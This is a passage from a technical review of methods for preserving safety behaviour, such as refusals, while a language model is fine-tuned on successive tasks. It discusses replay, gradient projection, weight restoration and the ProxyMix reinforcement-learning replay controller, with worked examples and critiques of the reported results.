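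Adding more safety data sometimes made the model less safe. Safety got worse as the share of BeaverTails examples grew. A few Aegis examples greatly improved safety, but adding more raised attack success again in some cases. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model may learn the particular risks in the selected examples too closely and handle other risks less well.

Fang and colleagues saw something similar when they raised the share of their own generated safety data from 10 to 30 per cent of the mathematics data. Llama 3's rate of harmful answers on WildJailbreak rose from 0.9 to 8.1 per cent. They attribute this to noise in the extra data, but the program may also have run out of corrected examples and filled the remaining places with ones the model already handled well. A developer who sees safety fall should therefore check the quality of the replayed data before adding more.

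### Protecting other skills during safety tuning

Some methods in this literature preserve general abilities while a model learns safety behaviour. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with orthogonal gradient projection. The method does not protect safety behaviour from later training on code or mathematics.

It takes several small datasets, each for one general ability such as reasoning or truthfulness, and computes a gradient on each. The program turns these gradients into a set of perpendicular directions, the columns of a matrix $U$, and discards any that nearly duplicate the others. It then removes every part of the safety gradient that lies along those directions:

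$$\tilde g_{\text{safe}} = g_{\text{safe}} - U\,(U^{\top} g_{\text{safe}}).$$

The gradients change as the model trains, so the program recomputes the protected directions at regular intervals. If the safety gradient is $(2, 1)$ and the one protected direction is $(1, 0)$, the step uses only $(0, 1)$. If the general ability's gradient were also $(1, 0)$, A-GEM would leave the step at $(2, 1)$, because the two gradients point broadly the same way and the step would improve both safety and the general ability. Orthogonal projection gives up that shared improvement to keep the general ability unchanged.

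Sun and colleagues tested the method on supervised safety tuning followed by DPO. The average gain across their safety and general benchmarks rose from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. This average combines both kinds of benchmark, so we can't tell from it how much general ability the projection preserved.

In the four-stage sequence, the projection method would suit a short round of safety tuning after the mathematics stage, when the model has several skills to lose. It needs examples of each skill but no large replay set. It has failed if the general scores fall despite the projection, or if the safety score barely improves because the projection removed too much of the safety gradient.

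One could reverse the roles and keep the task gradients away from several directions, one for safety and one for each earlier skill. With separate directions, a gain in code could not hide a loss in safety, as it can in A-GEM's single average. But this method would be least reliable right after safety tuning, when the safety gradient is small and its direction may be mostly noise.

### A test over six tasks

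Wang, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonious Parameter Adaptation in Continual Visual Instruction Tuning for Safety-Aligned MLLMs*, studied a situation closer to that of a developer who updates a model repeatedly. They took a safety-tuned model that accepts images and text and fine-tuned it on six datasets in turn, including image classification, science questions and questions about text in pictures. Without suitable protection, the model forgot earlier tasks and its safety kept declining as training moved through the datasets.

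Harmonious Parameter Adaptation lets each stage of training finish, then restores some of the old weights. To choose them, the program gives each weight in row $i$ and column $j$ of a layer a safety score:

$$\varepsilon_{ij} = \frac{\big(W_{t-1}(i,j) - W_t(i,j)\big)^2}{[H_s^{-1}]_{jj}}.$$

$W_{t-1}$ and $W_t$ are the layer's weights before and after the stage, and $H_s$ comes from the model's internal activity on a small set of safety examples. A weight gets a high score if training changed it a lot and the model relies on it when processing those examples. The program calculates a similar score for the new task and averages both scores over each column.

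The program first restores the old values of columns that matter for safety but not for the task. If it still has columns to restore, it moves on to those that matter for both, starting with the ones whose safety score is highest relative to their task score. It restores a larger share of columns in early layers than in later ones, which tend to hold more task-specific knowledge. For example, if the share were 40 per cent in the first layer and 20 per cent in the last, the program would restore 30 per cent of the columns in a layer halfway through.

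Wang and colleagues report that this preserved safety and reduced forgetting better than the methods they compared it with. It doesn't change the training procedure and needs only the previous weights and small sets of safety and task examples, which makes it attractive when the company can't replay its old data. The result comes from models that process images, so it may not carry over to a sequence of text datasets.

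Safety losses could accumulate over longer sequences because the method uses the model from the previous stage as the reference. Any loss that remains after one stage becomes part of the reference for the next. If each stage lowered safety by three points, six stages would lower it by 18, although no single drop would look alarming. Comparing every checkpoint with the original safety-tuned model would reveal the total loss.

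The method's extra safeguard against forgetting is also weaker than its description suggests. For the columns it doesn't restore, the program removes the part of the update that points in the same direction as the old weight matrix. A 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix can change in about 16.8 million independent directions, and this step blocks only one of them, the direction that scales the whole matrix up or down. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from the restored columns.

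### When a fixed rule is enough

For a single round of fine-tuning on known data, a fixed rule is often enough. A reasonable starting point is a low learning rate and a replay share of 1 to 5 per cent, made up of refusals and harmless prompts that the developer has checked. If the safety score stays within its normal variation and over-refusal doesn't rise, there's little reason to add a more complicated method. The same applies to a longer sequence if the rule passes this test at every stage.

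Some stages can do much more damage than others, and a fixed rule can't adjust for this. When Alssum and colleagues fine-tuned on clean data without protection, attack success was 6.2 per cent after film reviews and 66.0 per cent after mathematics. Replay doesn't remove these differences. Zhang and colleagues always added one selected Aegis example for every 100 task examples, but Llama 3's attack success rate was 0.6 per cent after pronoun questions and 15.0 per cent after code. A share of safety examples high enough to protect the code stage might cause over-refusal in the others.

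In a longer sequence, each earlier skill also needs a share of the replay. Suppose a model is trained on safety, then code, writing and mathematics, and a quarter of every 32-example batch is drawn equally from earlier stages. Safety examples fill all eight replay places during the code stage, four during writing and fewer than three during mathematics. Safety is less protected at each stage, even if mathematics damages it most. Reserving a fixed number of places for safety avoids this, but leaves fewer for code and writing, even when the extra safety examples aren't necessary.

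A developer can partly solve this with a simple threshold rule. For example, the rule could double the safety share when the safety score falls clearly below its starting value, and halve it when over-refusal rises. This needs no learning and anyone can inspect it. However, it acts only after some damage has occurred, and with a few hundred validation prompts it may miss a loss of less than about ten points. The developer would also need separate rules for code and writing, and a way to decide between them when all three scores fall at once. Learned replay shares are worth considering at that point.

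## Putting the safety score into the reward of a replay controller

A threshold rule adds safety examples only after the safety score has dropped. ProxyMix, Shihab and colleagues' replay controller, is meant to learn from many training runs when a drop is likely and to raise the share of safety examples beforehand. PPO trains it with a reward that includes the safety score. This adds only one term to the reward, but the term's effect depends on details that are easy to overlook, such as whether it uses the score itself or the change in the score.

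### From validation losses to replay shares

At each decision, the program measures the validation loss on every dataset the model has trained on so far. Raw losses are hard to compare because some kinds of text are harder to predict than others. For each dataset $i$, the program therefore subtracts the running mean $\mu_i$ of its past losses and divides by their running standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

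$$\tilde\ell_i^{(t)} = \frac{\ell_i^{(t)} - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}.$$

Suppose the safety loss has averaged 0.32 with a standard deviation of 0.04. A new reading of 0.40 gives a normalised loss of 2. If the code loss has averaged 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.12, a reading of 1.02 gives a normalised loss of 1. The code loss is further above its average in absolute terms, but the safety reading is more unusual.

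The controller's input is each normalised loss and its change since the last decision, with the places for future stages masked out.

The running mean can hide lasting damage. If the safety loss rises from 0.30 to 0.80 and stays there, the mean gradually climbs towards 0.80 and the normalised loss drifts back towards zero. The controller could then receive much the same input as it would for a model that had kept its refusals.

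The controller's input doesn't include the safety score either. The score affects the controller only through the reward, so the controller can learn which patterns of losses tend to go with a low score. But if refusals decline while the safety loss stays flat, as can happen when only the first token of the refusal changes, the controller can't detect the decline from its input.

A small neural network turns the input into one number $z_i$ for each dataset, and a softmax converts these numbers into replay shares:

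$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j \le k} e^{z_j}},$$

where $k$ is the current stage. During the writing stage, values of 2.0 for writing, 0 for code and 0.7 for safety give shares of 71, 10 and 19 per cent, or about 23, 3 and 6 places in a batch of 32. Only the differences between the numbers matter. An available dataset's share can become tiny but never exactly zero.

### What the reward pays for

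The program trains the language model on the chosen mixture for 50 steps and measures the losses again. The reward for that mixture is

$$r_t = -\Delta\ell_k \;-\; \lambda\,\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i<k}\max(0,\Delta\ell_i) \;+\; \beta\, S_t.$$

The first term rewards learning the current task, because $-\Delta\ell_k$ is positive when that task's loss falls. The second penalises forgetting by averaging the rises in the earlier datasets' losses, counting any fall as zero. The last term rewards safe behaviour through $S_t$, which is refusal accuracy minus $\gamma$ times the over-refusal rate.

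The weights $\lambda$ and $\beta$ determine how much each of the three parts of the reward counts relative to the others. Shihab and colleagues list the discount, the clipping limit and other PPO settings, but don't state $\lambda$, $\beta$ or $\gamma$, so readers can't reproduce the reward exactly or work out how much lost task progress a one-point gain in safety would offset.

The published pseudocode calculates the reward between choosing a new mixture and training on it. The losses available then reflect the previous mixture, so an implementation has to credit the reward to that earlier choice.

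### One decision, worked through

Suppose the model has finished the safety and code stages and is now in the writing stage, where the controller can choose between two data mixtures. Mixture A contains mostly writing, and mixture B replays more safety data. The example uses illustrative weights of $\lambda = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. Over-refusal is 12 per cent with either mixture, close to the rate that Shihab and colleagues measured after training on safety, code, writing and mathematics in that order.

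| | Mixture A | Mixture B |
|---|---|---|
| Change in writing loss | −0.30 | −0.12 |
| Change in safety loss | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| Change in code loss | −0.10 | 0 |
| Harmful prompts refused | 80% | 90% |
| Payment for progress | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Charge for forgetting | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Reward without the safety term | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Safety score $S$ | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Safety term $\beta S$ | 0.37 | 0.42 |
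| Full reward | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Without the safety term, A gets the higher reward because its faster progress on writing outweighs the penalty for forgetting. The fall in the code loss adds nothing to A's reward. With the safety term, B's reward is higher by 0.02.

This small margin depends heavily on the weights, and B scores higher only if $\beta$ is above 0.3. If the extra safety replay also raised B's over-refusal from 12 to 20 per cent, the two mixtures would tie.

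Measurement error could also reverse the result. At these weights, the reward favours B only if B's measured refusal rate is more than six points above A's. If each rate comes from 200 different prompts, the ten-point difference has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so measurement error alone would make the reward favour A at least one time in eight. PPO can average over many such decisions, but it needs more training runs when the readings are noisy.

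### Removing the safety term

Shihab and colleagues tested the contribution of the safety term by training a controller without it. They also removed parts of the input and compared all the versions with a loss-slope rule, which replays more from datasets whose validation loss is rising. These are the results on LLaMA-3-8B, averaged over the five task sequences:

| Controller | Average accuracy | Final forgetting | Safety score |
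|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ProxyMix | 66.9 | 8.6 | 85.8 |
| Without the safety term | 65.7 | 9.3 | 78.4 |
| Without changes in loss as input | 64.8 | 10.9 | 82.9 |
| With raw losses as input | 63.9 | 11.7 | 82.1 |
| Loss-slope rule | 63.1 | 12.8 | 79.4 |

Removing the safety term from the reward lowered the safety score by 7.4 points, to slightly below that of the simple loss-slope rule, but lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points. A developer who tracked only accuracy and forgetting would have thought the learned controller clearly better than the rule, even though it preserved safety no better.

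The paper reports no spread across runs for the ablation, so the one-point difference from the loss-slope rule could easily be chance. The 7.4-point drop is much larger than the spreads it reports for the complete methods, which are about half a point to one point.

The small fall in accuracy could come from the safety task alone, so it doesn't necessarily mean that the safety term also helped with the other tasks. If average accuracy counts safety as one of four tasks, a 7.4-point fall in the safety score would lower the average by about 1.9 points with no change in the other scores.

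The controller without the safety term already received a penalty when the safety validation loss rose, because safety was one of the earlier datasets. That penalty evidently wasn't enough. Perhaps the loss didn't reflect changes in behaviour that affected the safety score, or the penalty was too small. Replacing $\beta S$ with an additional penalty on the safety loss would help distinguish these explanations. If the safety score stayed near 85.8, the developer could train the controller without generating and judging any answers.

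### The score itself or the change in it

The loss terms in the reward measure changes in loss, while the safety term uses the safety score itself. Rewarding changes is common in this kind of work. *RL-Guided Data Selection for Language Model Finetuning* (2025), for example, trains a data-selection policy mainly on the change in a small model's validation loss, and also describes a reward for improvement in its validation accuracy.

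In the worked decision, B's reward is 0.02 higher whether the reward uses $S$ or the change in $S$, because both mixtures start from the same score. Over a whole run, the two versions give different totals, because a reward that uses $S$ itself adds to the total at every decision while the score stays high.

Suppose each of the four stages has six decisions, and $S$ falls by 0.10 at the start of the code stage and never recovers. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the controller's reward is 0.05 lower at each of the 18 remaining decisions, a total loss of 0.90. PPO discounts later rewards by 1 per cent per decision, which reduces this loss to 0.83. The same fall at the last decision lowers the total by only 0.05.

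This strongly rewards the controller for protecting safety behaviour early. The policy Shihab and colleagues obtained did replay the most safety data immediately after the safety stage, but that may be only because safety behaviour is most fragile then.

It also means that the reward favours good safety on average over good safety at the end. For example, one run of 18 decisions might have $S$ at 0.85 for the first 16 and 0.70 for the last two, while another has it at 0.70 for the first 12 and 0.85 for the last six. The safety terms add up to 7.5 in the first run and 6.75 in the second, but a developer who releases only the final model would want the second. Late repair is realistic, since Ung and colleagues nearly restored safety performance with about 113 examples. If the developer releases a model after every stage, though, the first run is better.

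A reward based on the change in $S$ would favour the better final model. Researchers know this kind of term as potential-based reward shaping, where "shaping" means adding an extra reward to guide learning. With a discount factor $d$ of 0.99, the term is

$$F_t = d\,S_{t+1} - S_t.$$

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, show what happens when one adds up such terms over a run of $T$ decisions:

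$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d^{\,t} F_t = d^{\,T} S_T - S_0.$$

All the scores between the first and the last cancel out. Every training run starts from the same checkpoint, so $S_0$ is always the same and only the final score can make a difference. With 24 decisions, $d^{\,T}$ is 0.79, so the final score keeps most of its weight. In an endless run that weight would fall to zero, as *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) explains.

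Ready-made code for this kind of shaping could remove the safety incentive. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reviews the classical result that adding such a difference, for a fixed scoring function, leaves the best policy unchanged. For runs of limited length, this holds in general only if the program counts the final score as zero. Otherwise, the extra term can change which policy is best (*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, 2023). That change is usually unwanted, but a safety term is meant to produce it, so the program must use the measured final score even if standard practice is to set it to zero.

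If the reward is based on the change in the safety score, the total depends heavily on the last reading, which has a standard error of about 3 points with 200 harmful prompts. Using the score itself lets random errors partly average out over the 24 readings. A larger validation set at the end of each run would reduce the error in the last reading.

PPO may also learn more slowly from one version than from the other, even if both have a sensible best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this in a small simulated grid where an agent had to cross a line of lava. Some agents received a shaping reward based on the straight-line distance to the goal, and others received one based on the shortest open path. Neither reward meaningfully changed the best policy, but only the shortest-path version clearly sped up learning. With the straight-line version, agents died in the lava more than twice as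 often early in training.

A simple compromise is to add $\beta S$ to the reward only at the end of each stage, so that the reward covers the safety of every model the developer might release. The controller would then receive only a few safety rewards per run, which would make it harder to determine which of its decisions had led to them.

### Why a recovered loss earns nothing

The forgetting term penalises rises in loss but does not reward falls, so a gain in one skill cannot offset a decline in another. In mixture A, counting the fall in the code loss would have reduced the average rise from 0.20 to 0.15, although better code doesn't make up for weaker refusals.

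The drawback is that the reward penalises fluctuations that do no lasting harm. Suppose the code loss rises by 0.2 and falls by 0.2 three times during the writing stage. The model ends the stage as good at code as it began, but the total penalty is 0.30, because each rise counts at half its size when there are two earlier datasets. If the code loss instead rose by 0.3 once and stayed there, the penalty would be only 0.15, so the controller would receive a higher reward even though the model had permanently lost some of its coding skill.

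Khabibullaev and Dandekar examined the mirror image of this term, a bonus for every step towards a goal with no charge for steps away from it. For any path that returns to its starting point, the bonuses add up to half the total movement in the underlying score:

$$\sum_t \max(0, \Delta\Phi_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_t |\Delta\Phi_t|.$$

$\Phi$ is the score that the bonus follows, in their case closeness to the goal. An agent could collect about as much reward by going back and forth between two squares as by reaching the goal, and no agent learned the task in their 20 runs with this bonus. A replay controller can't gain reward from such fluctuations because the ProxyMix term is a penalty, but it has little incentive to repair a damaged skill. Replaying more code leaves fewer places for writing, and the recovery in code adds nothing to the reward.

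The score in the last term fills this gap for safety, but code and writing have no such term. If replay brings $S$ back from 0.74 to 0.84, the controller's reward is 0.05 higher at every later decision.

One could fix this by recording each dataset's loss at the end of its own stage and measuring how far the current loss exceeds it. The reward would subtract any increase in that excess and add back any decrease. The three fluctuations would then add no net penalty, the permanent rise would still add a penalty of 0.15, and improvement beyond the original level would still not raise the reward. Apart from the discount, the total penalty would equal the forgetting that remains at the end. Shihab and colleagues didn't test a version like this.

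### Counting safety twice

In any sequence that begins with safety, the reward measures safety through both the safety loss and the safety score. In the worked decision, choosing A over B lowers the reward by 0.15 through the loss and by another 0.05 through the score.

Using both has some value because the loss can give an early warning and the score measures behaviour. But the balance between them shifts during training, because the safety loss gets all of the weight in the forgetting term in the code stage, half in the writing stage and a third in the mathematics stage, while $\beta$ stays the same. Using both also makes $\lambda$ and $\beta$ harder to interpret. A developer who raises $\lambda$ because the model is forgetting how to program also increases the protection of safety, perhaps to the point of over-refusal. Leaving the safety loss out of the average would make $\beta$ the only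 weight on safety, but it would also remove the early warning.

### A minimum score in place of a fixed weight

A developer who fixes $\beta$ chooses how much weight safety gets in the reward, but only finds out afterwards how much safety that produced. The developer can instead set a minimum safety score as a constraint, and the program adjusts $\beta$ until the controller reaches it.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought this approach to language models trained on human preferences. They trained one model to score how helpful an answer is and another to score how harmful it is, then looked for the most helpful policy whose average harm stayed below a limit:

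$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\nu \ge 0}\,\big[-J_R(\theta) + \nu\, J_C(\theta)\big].$$

$J_R$ is the average helpfulness and $J_C$ the amount by which average harm exceeds the limit. The multiplier $\nu$ rises while the model is over the limit and falls once it is under. For a replay controller, $\nu S$ would take the place of $\beta S$ in the reward, and the program would update the multiplier with a step size $\eta$:

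$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \nu + \eta\,(S_{\min} - S)\big).$$

Suppose the minimum is 0.80 and the controller repeatedly chooses between A and B. While $\nu$ is below 0.3, the controller chooses A, which has a safety score of 0.74, so $\nu$ rises. Above 0.3 it switches to B, which scores 0.84, so $\nu$ falls. In the long run it chooses B about 60 per cent of the time, because that gives an average of 0.80. The other 40 per cent of the readings are below the minimum.

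Dai and colleagues ran into the same limitation. They wanted every answer to be harmless, but found this too hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they constrained average harm instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that this method does not formally guarantee that the finished model will meet even the average limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods with stricter requirements, such as meeting the limit with high confidence or constraining the whole distribution of harm scores.

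Dai and colleagues also compared their adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the multiplier, as judged by GPT-4. Dai and colleagues tested no weights between 2 and 5, so a fixed weight in that range might have done as well as the multiplier.

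Han (2026), in *Safety as a Budget*, found one that did. He trained a small model that accepts images and text, using GRPO, a relative of PPO that generates several answers to each prompt and compares their rewards. The program limited the rate of harmful help and, separately, the rate of over-refusal. These are the results on about 1,000 harmful prompts that were not in the training data:

| Training | Harmful answers |
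|---|---|
| No limit | 12.2% |
| Limit of 20% | 12.0% |
| Limit of 10% | 7.6% |
| Limit of 5% | 6.5% |
| Fixed weight of 2 | 8.1% |
| Fixed weight of 1.42 | 12.0% |

Lower limits produced safer models, although the run with the 5 per cent limit hadn't reached that limit when training ended. The fixed weight of 2 did about as well as the 10 per cent limit, but Han had taken that value from the multiplier's peak in the constrained run. Fixing the weight from the start at 1.42, the value at which the multiplier settled, had almost no effect.

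This is evidence that a constraint can make it unnecessary to search for the right weight. The comparison of the two weights is less reliable because it rests on single runs. When Han repeated the experiment with the 10 per cent limit using three random seeds, the limit lowered harmful answers by 5.7 points in one run and by only 0.2 in another.

### What a constraint requires from the judge

A constraint needs more accurate safety measurements than a fixed weight does. If a judge scores safety 8 points too low every time, then with a fixed $\beta$ the error lowers the reward of both mixtures by the same amount, and B still has the higher reward. With a minimum of 0.80, the same error means the true score would have to be 0.88. If the controller can't reach that, the multiplier keeps rising and pushes the controller towards replaying little except safety data. A judge that scores safety too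 high can switch the constraint off while the model is still unsafe.

Han observed both failures. One of his scoring models put over-refusal at 18 per cent on answers where the labels gave 2 per cent, so meeting the 10 per cent limit would have required an actual rate of minus 6 per cent. The multiplier climbed, training pushed the model away from refusing, and harmful answers fell only from 13.1 to 11.9 per cent. When he used a few hundred labelled answers to correct the scores behind the limits and penalties, harmful answers fell to 6.1 per cent. In another test he deliberately lowered the harm scores, and the multiplier dropped to zero in all three runs.

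A replay controller can avoid much of this by setting the minimum safety score relative to the starting model's score. If the judge gives the safety-tuned model a score of 0.85, the developer can set the minimum at 0.82, and a constant bias in the judge affects both numbers equally. Scores also vary by chance, and with a few hundred prompts a three-point margin is about one standard error, so the controller should average several readings before it changes the multiplier.

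The way the program rescales rewards can also weaken the constraint. Standard GRPO divides each group's rewards by their spread. On Han's harmful prompts, raising the multiplier increased the differences between rewards and their spread by the same factor, so the division cancelled the multiplier's effect. The multiplier rose above 3, yet the model gave harmful answers 10.2 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent without a limit. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) show in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when a reward has several parts, raising one multiplier also changes how strongly the other parts affect training. They rescale each part separately before applying the multipliers.

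Shihab and colleagues also rescale the controller's rewards over each set of recorded decisions. The multiplier wouldn't cancel out completely there because the reward also contains progress and forgetting, but dividing the sum by its spread would shrink those two terms as the multiplier rose. Rescaling each term separately is risky if $S$ barely changes during a run, because most of its spread is then measurement error, and dividing by that spread gives the error as much weight as real progress on the task. A developer could divide $S$ by a fixed number instead. It is also worth checking whether the rescaling subtracts each run's own average, since that would remove most of the advantage of a run in which $S$ was high throughout.

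ProxyMix trains its controller over 200 complete runs, which leaves enough time to adjust a multiplier after each one. If $\eta$ is 0.5 and the final safety score stays 0.06 below the minimum, the multiplier would rise by 0.03 per run, from 0.5 to 1.0 in about 17 runs. Separate limits on refusal accuracy and over-refusal, like those in Han's experiments, would also remove the need to choose $\gamma$. The design is plausible but untested, since the constrained methods described here train a language model directly, not a replay controller. The multiplier would also stop adjusting once the controller was trained, so nothing would enforce the minimum when the controller chose data for a larger model.

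## Learning the controller on a small model and using it on a large one

A controller that learns by trial and error needs hundreds of complete training runs, which would take far too much compute on a large model. Shihab and colleagues therefore trained the ProxyMix controller on a small proxy model, Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million weights. They then used it unchanged on the target model, LLaMA-3-8B, which is about 20 times as large.

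### The cost of learning on the target

In reinforcement learning, an episode is one complete attempt at the task. For a replay controller, that is a full fine-tuning run through every stage. With four stages of 300 gradient steps each, an episode takes 1,200 steps and gives the controller only 24 rewards. The program then updates the controller, resets the language model to its starting checkpoint and begins again. Shihab and colleagues used 200 episodes, which would be 240,000 steps in this example, and kept only the controller.

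If $C_p$ is the cost of one episode on the proxy, $C_t$ the cost of one run on the target and $E$ the number of episodes, the two approaches cost

$$\text{proxy: } E\,C_p + C_t, \qquad \text{target: } E\,C_t + C_t,$$

leaving aside the cost of evaluation. The paper uses one target run with random replay as its unit. Training the controller on the proxy costs 1.4 units and using it for one run on the target costs 1.0, for a total of 2.4. Training it directly on the target costs 121, about 50 times as much.

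These figures don't fit the formula. With 200 episodes, learning on the target should take 201 runs. The compute reported for the proxy also looks too low. Compute grows roughly in proportion to model size, so 200 full-length episodes on a model a twentieth of the size should use about as much as 10 target runs. The figures reported for proxies with 160 million and 1.4 billion weights are likewise about a seventh of what this estimate gives. Perhaps the proxies trained on fewer examples in each episode, although the published pseudocode describes complete runs. If both methods used full-length episodes, the total compute would be about 11 target runs with the proxy and 201 without it, an 18-fold reduction.

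The proxy method still uses much less compute than learning the controller on the target model, but most developers would compare it with a fixed rule, which needs no controller. Ten extra target runs are hard to justify for a single update, but easier to justify if the developer can use the same controller for several models.

### Whether small and large models forget the same tasks

Once the controller is trained, the program freezes it. While the target trains, the controller receives its normalised validation losses, so the large model can get a different mixture from the small one. But the controller will choose well only if the same pattern of losses calls for a similar mixture in both models.

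Shihab and colleagues base this on an assumption they call forgetting mirroring, which is that the tasks a small model forgets most are also the ones a large model forgets most. To test it, they trained small and large models on all five task sequences with the same simple replay rule. They measured the relative forgetting of task $i$ between the end of its own stage and the end of a later stage $j$:

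$$\phi_{i \to j} = \frac{A_i(i) - A_i(j)}{A_i(i)},$$

where $A_i(j)$ is the score on task $i$ after stage $j$. If a small model's code score falls from 30 to 24 and a large model's from 70 to 56, both have a relative forgetting of 0.2.

They then compared the two models' rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If two rankings of four tasks differ only in the order of two neighbours, the correlation is 0.8.

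| Proxy | Target | Rank correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 6.9B | 0.81 | 0.70 to 0.89 |
| 410M | 6.9B | 0.90 | 0.82 to 0.95 |
| 1.4B | 8B | 0.89 | 0.80 to 0.94 |

These correlations are high, but the table omits the pair used in the main experiments, the 410M proxy and LLaMA-3-8B. For that pair the paper has only a scatter plot, in which most points lie near the diagonal.

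The rankings might also agree just because both models were trained on the tasks in the same order. A first-stage task is followed by more training than a third-stage task, so any model will probably forget it more. This could make the rankings similar even if the models tend to forget different kinds of task. A stricter test would compare only tasks followed by the same number of later stages, or train the models on the same tasks in several orders. If the order of training explains most of the ranking, a rule that replays earlier tasks more heavily might do nearly as well as the controller.

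A second measurement is less open to this objection. Shihab and colleagues compared which tasks' gradients agree or conflict in the small and large models, and reported similarities of 0.79, 0.88 and 0.91 for the three pairs. This suggests that the tasks interfere with each other in similar ways at both sizes, but it doesn't show that the same replay shares would be best for both.

The assumption is weakest for medical and legal data. A model with 410 million weights has learned little medicine or law, so its losses on those subjects may reveal little about what a larger model is forgetting. Large models may also have interactions between skills, such as mathematical reasoning and code, that small ones lack. Shihab and colleagues suggest using a larger proxy, adjusting the controller on the target, or switching to a cautious rule when the loss trends are unclear, but they tested only the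 larger proxy.

The paper gives no separate correlation for the medical and legal tasks, so it is hard to tell how much the weakness there matters. Final accuracy averaged 63.4 on the sequence of chat, medicine, law and code, compared with 70.1 on code, mathematics and chat. The lower score may reflect harder tests, since the paper doesn't report how other methods did on the medical and legal sequence. A developer working in these fields should compare the controller with ordinary replay to check that it helps.

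Testing the assumption on a new sequence also takes at least one full run on the target model, which the cost figures don't include. That run produces a fine-tuned model, which the developer may find is already good enough.

### Results on LLaMA-3-8B

The main comparison includes two other methods that choose replay data less flexibly. InsCL decides how much to replay from each earlier task by comparing that task's instructions with the current task's. DoReMi also learns on a small model, but transfers a single fixed mixture. The table shows averages over the five sequences. New-task accuracy is the average of each task's score right after the model is trained on it.

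| Method | Average accuracy | New-task accuracy | Final forgetting | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 48.9 | 72.4 | 32.6 | 54.7 |
| Random replay, 10% | 57.6 | 69.8 | 20.0 | 70.2 |
| Random replay, 30% | 60.1 | 67.0 | 15.9 | 75.4 |
| DoReMi | 62.9 | 68.3 | 13.2 | 79.2 |
| InsCL | 63.5 | 68.5 | 12.1 | 80.0 |
| ProxyMix | 66.9 | 70.4 | 8.6 | 85.8 |
| Controller trained on the target | 68.1 | 70.6 | 7.1 | 87.0 |

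More random replay reduced forgetting but made the model worse at new tasks. ProxyMix did better on both than 30 per cent random replay. Training the controller on the target model itself improved accuracy over InsCL, and ProxyMix achieved about three-quarters of that gain.

The accuracy lead over InsCL is 3.4 points, and the standard errors of the two averages are 0.4 and 0.5 points. Random variation between runs is therefore unlikely to explain the lead, though three seeds give only a rough estimate of that variation. All of these results come from a single preprint, which says the exact data splits, prompt templates and training logs will be provided but gives no link to them. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment.

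Some of the figures contradict each other. Average accuracy and new-task accuracy differ only by what the model gained or lost on each task after training on that task. With four tasks, the difference should be exactly three-quarters of the average loss on the first three. On the sequence that starts with safety, ProxyMix's two accuracies are 67.9 and 70.7, a difference of 2.8 points, but the reported average loss of 4.6 points implies a difference of 3.45. The medical and legal sequence has a similar discrepancy, while the other three sequences match to within about 0.2 points.

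InsCL's averages are further off. Its reported loss of 8.8 points implies that its two accuracies differ by at least 5.9, unless it improved on old tasks in some sequences, but they differ by only 5.0. Errors of this size wouldn't reverse the ranking, but they make the exact size of the lead uncertain.

### The sequence that starts with safety

Only one of the five sequences contains a safety stage, yet all five have safety scores. ProxyMix's safety score was 89.7 on the code, mathematics and chat sequence, higher than its 85.3 on the sequence that starts with safety. The first sequence had no safety dataset for the controller to replay. The safety behaviour might have come from refusals in the chat data or from earlier safety tuning, but the paper doesn't specify whether it used the base or the instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-3-8B. The average safety score is therefore weak evidence of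 how well ProxyMix preserves a safety stage.

The results for the sequence of safety, code, writing and mathematics are more relevant:

| Method | Refuses harmful prompts | Answers harmless prompts | Final forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replay, 10% | 58.7% | 89.1% | 22.4 |
| Random replay, 30% | 67.3% | 86.4% | 17.6 |
| DoReMi | 69.4% | 87.6% | 16.2 |
| Loss-slope rule | 73.5% | 87.0% | 14.2 |
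| InsCL | 74.8% | 87.2% | 13.7 |
| ProxyMix | 81.2% | 88.3% | 10.3 |
| Controller trained on the target | 82.5% | 88.1% | 9.1 |

Increasing random replay from 10 to 30 per cent raised refusal of harmful prompts by 8.6 points but lowered compliance with harmless ones by 2.7 points. ProxyMix refused more harmful prompts than InsCL and complied with more harmless ones, so its higher refusal rate doesn't come from refusing more prompts of both kinds.

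The size of the improvement is less certain because the paper gives neither the number of prompts nor the spread between runs for these rates. If each rate came from 200 separate prompts, the 6.4-point lead over InsCL would have a standard error of 4.1 points and could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 prompts, the standard error would be 1.8 points and the lead would be convincing. The 1.1-point difference in compliance is too small to mean much in either case.

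These rates also help to explain the safety score of 85.3, which is too high for the published formula. ProxyMix refused 11.7 per cent of harmless prompts, so a weight of 0.5 on over-refusal would give it a score of 75.4 and InsCL 68.4. The plain average of ProxyMix's refusal and compliance rates is 84.8, much closer to the reported score. Shihab and colleagues may have used an average of some kind for the results table. If they also used it in the reward, the controller was not trained on the reward described in the paper.

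On this sequence, the controller sensibly replayed less safety data while the model was learning to code, then more during the writing stage, before the safety validation loss peaked. Shihab and colleagues take this as evidence that the controller anticipates forgetting. But its input also includes the stage number and progress through the stage, so it may have learned the timing from those rather than from the losses.

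### Which parts of the controller matter

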